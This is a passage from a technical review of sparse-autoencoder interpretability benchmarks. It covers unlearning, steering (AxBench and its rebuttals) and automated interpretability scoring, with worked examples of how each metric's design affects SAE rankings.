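The unlearning test requires less detailed knowledge of what to look for. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, wanted to remove a model's knowledge of a hazardous subject while keeping the rest of its knowledge. They selected latents by comparing a "forget" corpus on the subject with a "retain" corpus of general text.

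For each latent, they measured the share of tokens on which it fires in each corpus. They discarded latents that fire too often in the retain corpus, ranked the rest by how often they fire in the forget corpus, and took the top few. Suppose the subject to forget were chess:

| Latent | Fires in forget corpus | Fires in retain corpus | Result with a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 5% | 5% | Discarded |
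| Chess pieces | 4% | 0.02% | Ranked first |
| Competitions | 3% | 0.6% | Ranked second |
| Endgame theory | 0.1% | 0.001% | Ranked third |

With a stricter limit of 0.1%, the latent for competitions would also go. SAEBench tries both limits and selects either 10 or 20 latents.

The intervention then sets each selected latent to a fixed negative value whenever it fires. Zero-ablation did not work. When Farrell and colleagues set a single relevant latent to zero in one case study, the model still gave the correct answer to a question with a probability above 0.99. When they set it to around −20, the model was equally confident in a wrong answer. The latent's highest natural value in that material was about 11, so the successful edit moved it nearly twice as far from zero, in the negative direction.

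An SAE can therefore do well on this test without the completeness that SCR and TPP require. To see whether the edit did anything more specific than disrupt the model, Farrell and colleagues kept the selected latents as the trigger but pushed the activation along the directions of randomly chosen latents. On the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, the random directions produced much less unlearning and harmed general text prediction more. On an older Gemma model, they worked just as well as the real directions. So a latent can sometimes succeed at this test just by detecting the subject, even if its direction has no special role in the model's answer.

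### Scoring under a side-effect limit

The score depends on four-option multiple-choice questions. A model can guess correctly, so both studies use only questions that the unmodified model gets right in all 24 orders of the options. To measure side effects, they apply the same filter to unrelated questions on American history, geography, computer science and human ageing.

Karvonen and colleagues run each SAE with every combination of the two limits, the two numbers of latents and four negative values from −25 to −200, which makes 16 settings. They keep the settings in which accuracy on the unrelated questions stays above 0.99, then take the lowest accuracy on the subject to be forgotten. Since higher scores are better and ineffective SAEs score near zero, the published score is evidently one minus this accuracy. Four invented settings show how the limit works:

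| Latents | Set to | Accuracy on forgotten subject | Accuracy on other subjects | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −25 | 0.92 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 10 | −100 | 0.70 | 0.993 | Yes |
| 20 | −100 | 0.55 | 0.97 | No |
| 20 | −200 | 0.30 | 0.90 | No |

The score is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. The last setting removes far more knowledge but does too much damage elsewhere. The limit is so strict that a few answers can change the score. Farrell and colleagues had 300 unrelated questions for Gemma-2-2B's chat version, and with that many, a third mistake would rule out a setting.

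By editing 10 to 20 latents, Farrell and colleagues made the model fail a large share of the questions. An existing fine-tuning method did less harm to performance on unrelated questions for a similar amount of unlearning, but more harm to general text prediction. They concluded that either SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve a great deal. They also noted that their method changes only activations, so the knowledge remains in the model's weights.

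Later work has focused on the intervention. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports that unlearning with SAEs can be effective if the edit depends on the context and not just on whether a latent fires on the current token. *CRISP* (2025) also selects latents by comparing two corpora, but then trains the model to suppress them. If these methods work better with the same kind of SAE, part of a low SAEBench score is due to the benchmark's use of fixed negative values.

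The unlearning score also depends heavily on the layer. On Gemma Scope, Karvonen and colleagues found the best scores at earlier layers. At the latest layers they tested, 19 in Gemma-2-2B and 31 in Gemma-2-9B, scores were near zero at every width, possibly because the model has already moved the relevant information to other tokens by then, as it does with first letters in the absorption test. A late-layer SAE could therefore have excellent latents for the subject and still fail, so the score is suitable only for comparing SAEs at the same layer.

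The unlearning test uses only one set of questions, because Gemma-2-2B knew too little to be tested on the other unlearning datasets that Karvonen and colleagues looked at. Those questions are an imperfect measure of knowledge. Farrell and colleagues found that the older Gemma model could answer 39 of its 172 usable questions correctly from the options alone, whatever their order, presumably because the options contained clues.

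### Does comparing two corpora come closer to discovery?

One could argue that the unlearning test measures discovery, because the user has to name only a subject. RAVEL needs a label for every attribute, but in the unlearning test the user supplies two sets of text and gets back a list of latents. In the chess example, the user would not have to know that endgame theory exists. The test resembles the headline study in this respect. The latent in Farrell and colleagues' case study responds to natural selection and adaptation, a narrower idea than the subject they set out to remove.

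I think the argument is right about the selection step, which could help researchers look for unknown concepts within a known subject. But ranking by frequency favours common concepts, so the latent for endgame theory comes third in the example and would not be selected from a longer list. The comparison also picks up differences between the corpora other than subject. If the forget corpus were research papers and the retain corpus were encyclopedia articles, latents for citations would rank highly too.

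The score includes no credit for what the selection finds. As with SCR, nobody has to read the latents, so a set that no one could interpret can still score well. Suppressing a latent doesn't change the score if none of the questions depend on the concept it represents. The score also doesn't measure side effects on poetry or law, because the unrelated questions cover only four subjects.

Farrell and colleagues also tried selecting latents by their estimated effect on the model's answers to the test questions, instead of by their frequency in the two corpora. On the older Gemma model, this method caused slightly fewer side effects, but it requires questions with known answers, so the user must specify more in advance.

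## What does AxBench measure, and does its verdict on steering stand?

AxBench's steering test measures whether a method can bring a named concept into a model's answers, whereas the unlearning test suppresses a subject. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting concepts, but several groups have since disputed the conclusion about steering.

### Where the concepts came from

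AxBench takes its concepts from the labels that Neuronpedia, a website about SAE latents, publishes for Gemma Scope's latents, so each concept is paired with a latent from the start. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers: 10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B, and 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B.

A language model wrote the positive and negative texts. Positive texts respond to an ordinary instruction and include the concept, while negative texts leave it out. Some negative test texts are deliberately hard because they use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For "baseball", such a text might describe a bat in a cave.

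So each concept in the test came from an SAE. AxBench then gave every method the concept, by name or through examples, and scored the method only on detecting or producing it. The SAE's score did not reflect that it had supplied the concept.

The arrangement can even put the SAE at a disadvantage. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" in texts about rivers, but its label is "banking". The language model writes examples about finance, and a linear probe trained on them learns to detect finance. The SAE is still scored on its river latent, so a wrong label lowers its score without affecting the other methods. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their SAE results depend on label quality.

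### Detecting the concepts

For detection, most methods score every token, and a text's score is its highest token score. Wu and colleagues then compute the AUC for each concept and average it over all 500.

The simplest method that uses activations is difference in means. It averages the activations on positive texts, does the same for negative texts, and subtracts:

$$w = \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-}.$$

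If activations average (3, 1) on French texts and (0, 1) on others, the difference $w$ is (3, 0), which points along the French direction. The dot product of $w$ with a new activation indicates how French the text is. This method requires no training, only the two averages.

These are the average AUCs over the four layers:

| Method | What it uses | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Labelled texts | 0.942 |
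| Linear probe | Labelled texts | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1 | Labelled texts | 0.938 |
| Prompting | A language model that reads the text and the concept's name | 0.929 |
| SAE-A | The latent that best separates the labelled texts | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | Word counts from labelled texts | 0.914 |
| SAE | The latent whose label supplied the concept | 0.695 |

The two SAE rows use the same SAEs. When Wu and colleagues chose latents using labelled examples instead of the published descriptions, the AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So most of the SAE's deficit came from how latents were paired with labels, and a better latent usually existed. But the SAE with these latents still did no better than ordinary probes, as Kantamneni and colleagues also found, and it barely beat a classifier that only counts words. Many of the test's concepts seem to be identifiable from a few characteristic words.

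### How AxBench scores steering

For each concept, Wu and colleagues sample ten instructions. They try a range of steering strengths, use five of the instructions to choose the best strength, and score the model's answers to the other five. To steer with an SAE, they add a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations.

The competing methods differ in how much they can change. For prompting, a language model writes an instruction telling the model being steered to include the concept. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, trains small additions to the model's weights on texts containing the concept. LoReFT keeps the weights fixed and trains an edit to the activations that is limited to a few directions.

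ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction $w$ for both detection and steering. It detects a concept on token $j$ with $\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x_j)$, much like a latent. During training it also shifts each activation:

$$x_i' = x_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \text{ReLU}(w \cdot x_j)\right) w.$$

The term in brackets is the average detection value on the $k$ tokens where it is highest, so the shift is large only if $w$ detects the concept. Training adjusts $w$ so that the shifted model gives high probability to texts that contain the concept, and penalizes detection values outside the top $k$. A direction does badly on this objective unless it both detects the concept and helps the model write about it.

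GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then judges each answer. It gives three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: whether the concept is present, whether the answer relates to the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

where $c$, $i$ and $f$ are the three ratings. As any rating approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and the score falls to zero, so an answer with a zero on one rating scores zero overall.

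Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, print some rated answers that show how the scoring works. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly gave the French for "good evening" when asked, then warned about excessive drinking. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave that answer 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 0.

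An ordinary mean would have given the Beijing answer 1, and a fluent answer from an unsteered model, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2, would have scored 1.33. The harmonic mean gives both 0, which is sensible for a steering test. But it also means that you can't tell from a low average why a method failed. The latent may have had no effect, or an effect so strong that the model no longer answered the question.

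### What the steering scores were

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
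| SAE | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

The maximum score is 2, so even prompting is far from perfect. The SAE average of 0.165 is very low, about what a method would get by scoring 1 on one answer in six and zero on the rest.

The methods rank quite differently on detection and steering. The linear probe was second at detection but last in this table. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved the SAE's detection but did not improve its steering. One reason a good detector can steer poorly is that a classifier may use part of its weights to cancel out unrelated signals. Those weights help it tell texts apart, but adding them to an activation has no clear meaning. Jørgensen and Hansen raise the same problem for SAEs, and it is why researchers steer with a latent's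 decoder direction instead of its encoder weights.

Wu and colleagues also keep a public leaderboard, on which later methods have overtaken some of these. HyperSteer, a trained method, has a small lead over prompting. Its average covers only layer 20 of each model, where it scores 0.917 and prompting scores 0.903. Prompting's overall average is 0.894.

### Latents that read and latents that write

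In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that AxBench used the wrong latents. Neuronpedia's descriptions are based on the texts that activate a latent, but a latent that responds to a concept in the input may do little to produce it in the output.

They measure the two roles separately. Both scores start with the logit lens, a technique that passes a latent's direction straight to the model's final layer to see which tokens it would promote. They keep the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on this list. For the output score, they turn the latent up strongly on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and look at the token from the list that the model now ranks highest. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of size $V$, its value is

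$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p,$$

and the output score is how much this value rises when they turn the latent up. On a neutral opening the value beforehand is close to zero, so one run of the model is enough.

A latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2, for example, responds to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 whose direction promotes "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was turned up to a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

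In a random sample of 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical in the first half of the model, and high output scores in the last third. Removing latents with low output scores also improved steering within the later layers, so depth alone does not explain the difference.

Arad and colleagues then applied this filter to AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B:

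| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported it | 0.602 | 0.580 |

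They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement. That is roughly correct compared with AxBench's published scores, but much of the gain appeared before they applied any filter. Compared with their own unfiltered rerun, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that the unfiltered rerun scored higher than AxBench's published results because of different instructions or an unstable judge. They also used a different model as the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

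Another likely cause is the order in which Arad and colleagues averaged. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over the five answers first and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer is about the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction but ignores the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Both answers score zero on AxBench. Averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2 and a score of 3/(1 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.2, although neither answer meets both requirements. Averaging first can only raise a score or leave it unchanged, so the rerun isn't directly comparable with AxBench's baselines.

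### Dropping concepts raises the average

A more serious problem is that Arad and colleagues exclude concepts whose latents fail the filter from their average. They then compare that average with baselines that cover every concept.

If the SAE scored 0.9 on two of ten concepts and 0.1 on the other eight, its average would be 0.26. A filter that kept only the two good latents would raise the average to 0.9, although no latent would steer better than before. If prompting scored 0.9 on all ten concepts, the two averages would then be equal, but a user who wanted one of the other eight concepts would still have to use prompting. A fair comparison would rerun the baselines on the remaining concepts, or search for a second latent for each concept that the filter removed.

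*From Input to Output* (2026) shows this drawback by plotting the steering score against coverage, the share of concept–latent pairs that a filter keeps. It tests 500 AxBench pairs from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, where the unfiltered SAE scored 0.140. In the paper's own filter, a language model judges each latent from descriptions of what activates it and what it does to the output. With this filter, the area under the curve was 30.5% higher than with the output-score filter, and 23.2% better than with no filter. If both percentages refer to the same area, the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter (1.232/1.305 ≈ 0.94), though on a smaller model than the one in Arad and colleagues' AxBench experiment.

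Other work supports the idea that some latents steer much better than others. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and found only a weak link between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it steers. In an earlier version (2025), they selected latents by how much turning each one up changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average SAE score on AxBench's scale from 0.133 to 0.328 for Gemma-2-2B and from 0.171 to 0.399 for Qwen-2.5-3B. These gains show that some latents steer well, but they don't show whether a particular concept has such a latent.

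### Choosing latents with labelled posts

Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal of AxBench, and they suspect the problem lies more in the labels than in the latents. They matched latents to tags that users had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, instead of asking a language model to describe each latent. The posts came from 11 of the site's question-and-answer forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports.

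For each latent and each post, they computed the share of tokens on which the latent fires. They predicted that a post had a given tag if this share exceeded a threshold, which they tuned for each pair of latent and tag. If a latent fires on 30 of a post's 200 tokens, the share is 15%, so the post is predicted to have the tag at a threshold of 10% but not at 20%. They then compared the predictions with the actual tags, using a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common each tag is. They discarded tags with too few posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches.

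The correction also lets them choose how heavily to penalise false positives, and they chose a heavy penalty. A writer who mentions Europe in passing may not tag the post "Europe", so a latent that fires on the mention appears wrong. The heavy penalty favours high thresholds, which count a post only if the latent fires often in it, so they miss some posts that do have the tag.

They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, with a separate strength for each latent. They say AxBench used the same strength for every latent. On several forums, the selected latents scored about the same as AxBench's published figure for LoRA and far above its figure for SAEs, but prompting still did better.

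Jørgensen and Hansen changed the list of concepts but did not rerun LoRA on the new one, which weakens their comparison with LoRA. LoRA might also have scored higher on the new list, since tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many of Neuronpedia's descriptions and prompting scored higher on them. The concepts were also chosen because an SAE latent matched them unusually well, so the test provides little evidence about concepts that users pick for other reasons.

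They have evidence that easier concepts don't explain the whole gain. When the judge rated whether the concept was present, the gap between SAEs and prompting was small for their pairs and much larger for 100 random pairs from Neuronpedia. If the tags had just been easier for any method to express, the gap might have remained. This supports their claim that the tags describe the latents' effects more accurately than the old labels did. They also found that the selected latents steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the gain doesn't come only from rewording.

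The result did not carry over to a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, where attempts to steer with a public collection of SAEs did not work well.

### Do the two replies agree?

Both replies attribute AxBench's steering result to the choice of latents, but they disagree about how to choose them. Arad and colleagues conclude that the inputs that activate a latent are of little use for predicting whether it will steer the model. Jørgensen and Hansen selected latents mainly by their inputs, and removing the output score from their procedure made only a modest difference. This surprised them because a latent that correlates with a topic may not cause the model to write about it.

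The way Jørgensen and Hansen summarise a latent's activity may explain the difference. A latent that fires on a large share of a post's tokens probably tracks what the post is about. The "primary" latent fires on one word, so it would rarely fire on enough tokens to be selected. SAE-A also used labelled examples, but it scored each text by the latent's highest value on any single token, so a latent that detects one word can score well. This is only a hypothesis, because the difference could also arise from SAE-A having to find a latent for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the best matches. Nobody has compared the two selection methods on the same list of concepts.

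Smaller studies complicate the picture further:

- *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking the latents with the highest statistical association with a behaviour is not the best strategy. Latents whose directions lie close to a probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, so the paper recommends adding them, on the theory that feature splitting has scattered one concept over several latents.
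- *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which tries to make a model talk about the Eiffel Tower, found that steering several latents for the tower was only marginally better than steering one good one. Its best result beat what AxBench would suggest but fell short of a simple instruction in the prompt.
- Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, also recommends a single latent. A constant push often made the model repeat one word, so Xie let the strength fade from token to token. A latent for reasoning then did better than difference in means on mathematics benchmarks and equally well on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions.

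Xie's result matters because difference in means is a fairer baseline than prompting for judging an SAE's directions. Difference in means and SAE steering both push the activation along one line. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that a chat model's developers trained it to follow prompts, which gives prompting a large advantage. This objection doesn't matter to someone who only wants the model to mention baseball, since prompting takes less effort and works better.

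### What remains of the verdict

AxBench's ranking still holds for a user who looks up a concept on Neuronpedia, takes the latent with that label and increases its activation. Jørgensen and Hansen's test of random Neuronpedia pairs largely reproduced the poor scores. None of the replies shows SAEs matching prompting, and they barely affect the detection result.

Some SAE latents steer well, although their published labels are a poor guide to which ones. The broader reading of AxBench, that SAE directions are unsuitable for steering, is therefore no longer tenable. But neither of the two main replies shows that SAEs match fine-tuning for a concept chosen in advance, because the SAE influenced which concepts were counted in both. Testing that would require fixing a list of concepts without consulting any SAE, giving each method the same examples, and counting the concepts for which the SAE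 has no good latent when averaging its score.

The judge's ratings add some uncertainty too. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that plainly showed the effect of a latent but still got 0 for the concept. With a latent labelled "spain" turned up, the model wrote a code comment in Spanish. With one labelled "training", it drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. Both answers would have scored 0 overall anyway, because the first also got 0 for the instruction and the second got 0 for fluency. But with a latent labelled "cavalry", the model mentioned a horse in its answer about a sentence on chicken, and the concept rating alone made the overall score 0.

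### Steering as a check on a find

Suppose one of the 500 descriptions had named a concept that nobody expected a language model to represent. The discovery would have come from the SAE and whoever or whatever read its latents. AxBench would then have had a language model write examples of the concept, trained a difference-in-means direction on them, and very probably given that direction a higher score than the SAE. Peng and colleagues also distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones.

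Wu and colleagues also released dictionaries of ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means directions with the benchmark, trained on the scale of an SAE, so that users could have thousands of concepts ready for steering. These directions may well work better than the latents they replace, but they have the same dependence on an existing list of concepts, which in this case came from SAE labels.

Steering is more useful after a researcher has found a candidate latent. A description based on activating texts may reflect a quirk of the dataset, as when the latent for AI-written text turned out to respond to full stops. If turning a latent up makes a model write about baseball in answers to unrelated questions, such a quirk is a much less likely explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen see this as the main research value of steering, which they otherwise describe as "controlled damage" to the model.

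The output score could also help with the search, since it requires no named concept or labelled data. Computing it took Arad and colleagues about 6 seconds per latent on one graphics card, so an SAE with 16,000 latents would take a little over a day. A researcher could then examine the latents with strong effects first. She would still have to notice something new in them, and the ranking would favour latents that promote a recognisable set of words.

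That preference also makes a low steering score weak evidence against a discovery. AxBench's judge looks for the concept in the text, but a variable can affect what a model does without being mentioned there. For example, the directions for known and unknown people in *Do I Know This Entity?* affected refusals and invented answers. A judge checking whether the answers mention "familiar people" could give them all 0. To test a discovery like this, a researcher has to predict the specific change in behaviour that the variable should cause, and then measure that change.

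## Does automated interpretability scoring detect new concepts?

Automated interpretability is the SAEBench metric that looks most like a test of discovery, because it starts with the SAE's latents. The probing, deletion and steering tests all start with a concept that someone has already named. In automated interpretability, a language model describes what each latent responds to, and the score depends on how well the description predicts where the latent fires. The test can therefore include a latent for a concept no one expected, and the description might bring that concept to a researcher's attention.

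### From predicting activations to picking passages

Researchers first used the method on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues showed GPT-4 some texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2 and asked it for a short description of the pattern. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token in a set of texts. The simulation score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

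Simulation is expensive because the judge must predict the activation at every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced cheaper tests. In detection, the judge reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether marked tokens fit the description. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the estimated cost for 100,000 latents was $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper version of simulation. People's ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted the texts had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

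SAEBench uses a form of detection. Karvonen and colleagues sample 1,000 latents from each SAE, excluding those that never fire. GPT-4o-mini writes a description of each latent from the passages on which it fires most strongly and others drawn with probability proportional to activation. The activating tokens are marked in these passages.

In the second stage, GPT-4o-mini gets the description and 14 unmarked passages in random order, and has to pick the passages that activate the latent. Two of the 14 are among those that activate it most strongly, two are sampled with weighting by activation, and ten are random.

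### What a judge that always says no would score

Karvonen and colleagues describe the score as the accuracy of these predictions and mention no correction for the unequal numbers. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that answers "no" every time gets 10 of 14 right, or 0.71. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on activating passages and the accuracy on the others, would give this judge 0.50:

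| Judge's answers | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Always "yes" | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Finds two of the four activating passages | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Finds all four, but also picks two random ones | 0.86 | 0.90 |

A plain score of 0.80 is therefore only 30% of the way from this uninformative judge to a perfect one. This matters less when comparing SAEs, because they are all scored on the same test. But plain accuracy can't distinguish a description that misses half the activating passages from one that is slightly too broad.

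The weighted draw also favours strong activations. Suppose a latent fires at strength 10 on 10 passages about chess and at strength 1 on 100 passages with nothing in common. The two strongest passages are about chess, and on average one of the two from the weighted draw is too. A judge given the description "chess" would get about 13 of 14 right, or 0.93, although only 9% of the passages on which the latent fires are about chess. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples worked less well on weaker activations, and noted that a test using only strong examples would hide this.

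Fuzzing can be gamed in a different way. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing runs for 500 latents that Neuronpedia had stored. A rule that only counted the marked tokens and ignored the description had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models used as judges. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code. The judges rarely used a related cue, the position of the marks, in the few cases where such use could be detected. SAEBench's test passages have no marks, so these rules don't apply to them. But Chen also recommends reporting each score beside that of the best rule that ignores the description, and this would suit SAEBench too, where the obvious rule is to always answer "no".

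### What the score can tell apart

Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's SAEs scored much higher on automated interpretability than neurons, principal components or single entries of the activation vector. Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents scored well above neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. This is good evidence that short descriptions predict the activity of SAE latents better than they predict the activity of neurons.

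The metric is much less useful for choosing between SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier studies struggled to find statistically significant differences between architectures, although Anthropic's team had found that most newer ones beat the standard ReLU version. *C2R* (2026) reports that its new training method, meant to reduce feature splitting and absorption, did not significantly change the interpretability score.

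The test could easily miss a reduction in absorption. According to *DECODE* (2026), latents affected by absorption can each look as if they represent a single concept, so scoring them one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose the latent that fires on every mammal except pigs is described as "mammals". This gap can cause the judge to make a mistake only if one of the ten random passages mentions pigs. If one passage in a thousand mentions pigs, about 1% of tests will include one.

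Splitting might even raise the score, because a latent for commas is easier to describe than one for a mixture of punctuation marks. This could help explain why wider SAEs scored better on interpretability in SAEBench while most architectures got worse at separating concepts.

### SAEs trained on random networks

If a high score showed that an SAE had found what a model learned, an SAE trained on a model that had learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three random versions. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, but kept the trained embeddings (the vectors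 that represent input tokens) in one of them.

As a control in which the score should fail, they also fed the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared, so no word had a stable representation. They then scored 100 latents from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing.

The control scored near chance, but the random models often scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap between random and trained models was narrower in larger models. The control's low score is also some evidence against Chen's objection, because a judge relying on the marks alone should have done well on the control too.

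Random networks can produce describable latents because they still give each word a consistent representation. One latent from a random version of the largest model responded to "small" and another to "tasks". The language model can easily describe such latents, even though the network has learned nothing about either word.

Some algebra shows how this structure can survive. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of feature values and $D$ contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

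$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

Changing the directions leaves the sparse values $z$ the same, so an SAE may still recover those values. In small simulations, networks with a ReLU layer seemed to preserve sparse structure or create more of it. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their results on language models.

They did find a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_i$ is the share of its activation that falls on token $i$, the entropy in bits is

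$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A latent that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. In the trained version of the largest model, some latents had high entropy and a high interpretability score, so a single description covered many different words. The average score doesn't show this difference. High entropy alone doesn't indicate quality, because the control's latents had high entropy but poor descriptions.

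### Why SAEBench found a small gap

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, with SAEs of about 16,000 latents trained on either the finished model or the model before training. The finished model's SAEs scored slightly better on interpretability and much better on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement arises because they used detection and Heap and colleagues used fuzzing. Suppose a latent activates on "bank" only in texts about rivers, but its description is "the word bank". In fuzzing, the judge correctly accepts a marked "bank" and rejects other marked words. In detection, the judge also picks passages about finance, which do not activate the latent. Fuzzing can therefore overrate descriptions that name the right word but omit its context.

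This can't be the whole explanation, because Heap and colleagues also ran detection on Pythia-1B and again found similar results for trained and random models. The studies also differed in SAE size, judge and scoring rule. Heap and colleagues' SAEs had 64 latents for every entry of the activation vector, or about 131,000 on this model.

The two results may not conflict much, since a slight advantage for the trained model is compatible with similar scores. SAEBench also samples ten times as many latents from each SAE, so it can detect smaller differences. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the difference between two SAEs would be about 0.021 with 100 latents each and 0.007 with 1,000. A true gap of 0.02 would therefore be hard to see with 100 latents but clear with 1,000. Neither study supports treating a high score as proof that an SAE has found something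 the model learned.

### What the average leaves out

The score doesn't depend on whether a concept was expected. A latent for commas and a latent for an unsuspected sign of deception both score 1 if their descriptions work perfectly. The deception latent is also unlikely to affect the average score. In an SAE with 65,000 latents, a sample of 1,000 includes it about 1.5% of the time. Even when the sample includes it, improving its score from 0.71 to 1 would raise the average by only 0.0003.

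Nor does the metric test whether the model uses the concept, since the judge predicts when a latent fires and nobody intervenes on the latent. Paulo and colleagues address this with intervention scoring. They turn a latent up, collect the text that the model writes, and measure how much this text raises the probability that another language model assigns to the description:

$$S = \mathbb{E}[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{text with intervention})] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(\text{description} \mid \text{ordinary text})].$$

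If the probability is 0.02 after ordinary text and 0.08 after text produced with the latent turned up, the contribution is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Paulo and colleagues compare interventions at a fixed strength, because a strong enough intervention can make a model repeat a few words that are easy to describe. Trained SAEs scored higher than randomly initialised ones on this measure.

The average also ignores what an SAE has failed to find. Suppose one SAE has 10,000 latents that all score 0.95, and another has the same 10,000 plus 5,000 that score 0.80. The second SAE ranks lower because its average is 0.90. That ranking is reasonable if the additional latents are noise, but not if they represent real variables that are difficult to describe, because the first SAE then ranks higher despite missing them.

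### Harder passages and other sources of description

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made the judge's task harder by supplementing random passages with ones that activate another latent with a similar direction, but not the latent being described. If a latent for French recipes has the description "recipes", random passages will rarely expose the error, but an English recipe will. Two language models from different developers tested each other's descriptions. The study also used AUROC, another name for the AUC, so a judge that gives every passage the same answer scores 0.5 regardless of how many passages activate the latent.

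*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more detailed test. The judge predicts how strongly a latent fires on each document by placing the document in one of several bands, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and correct bands. This could reveal the flaw in the chess description if the test includes enough weak activations.

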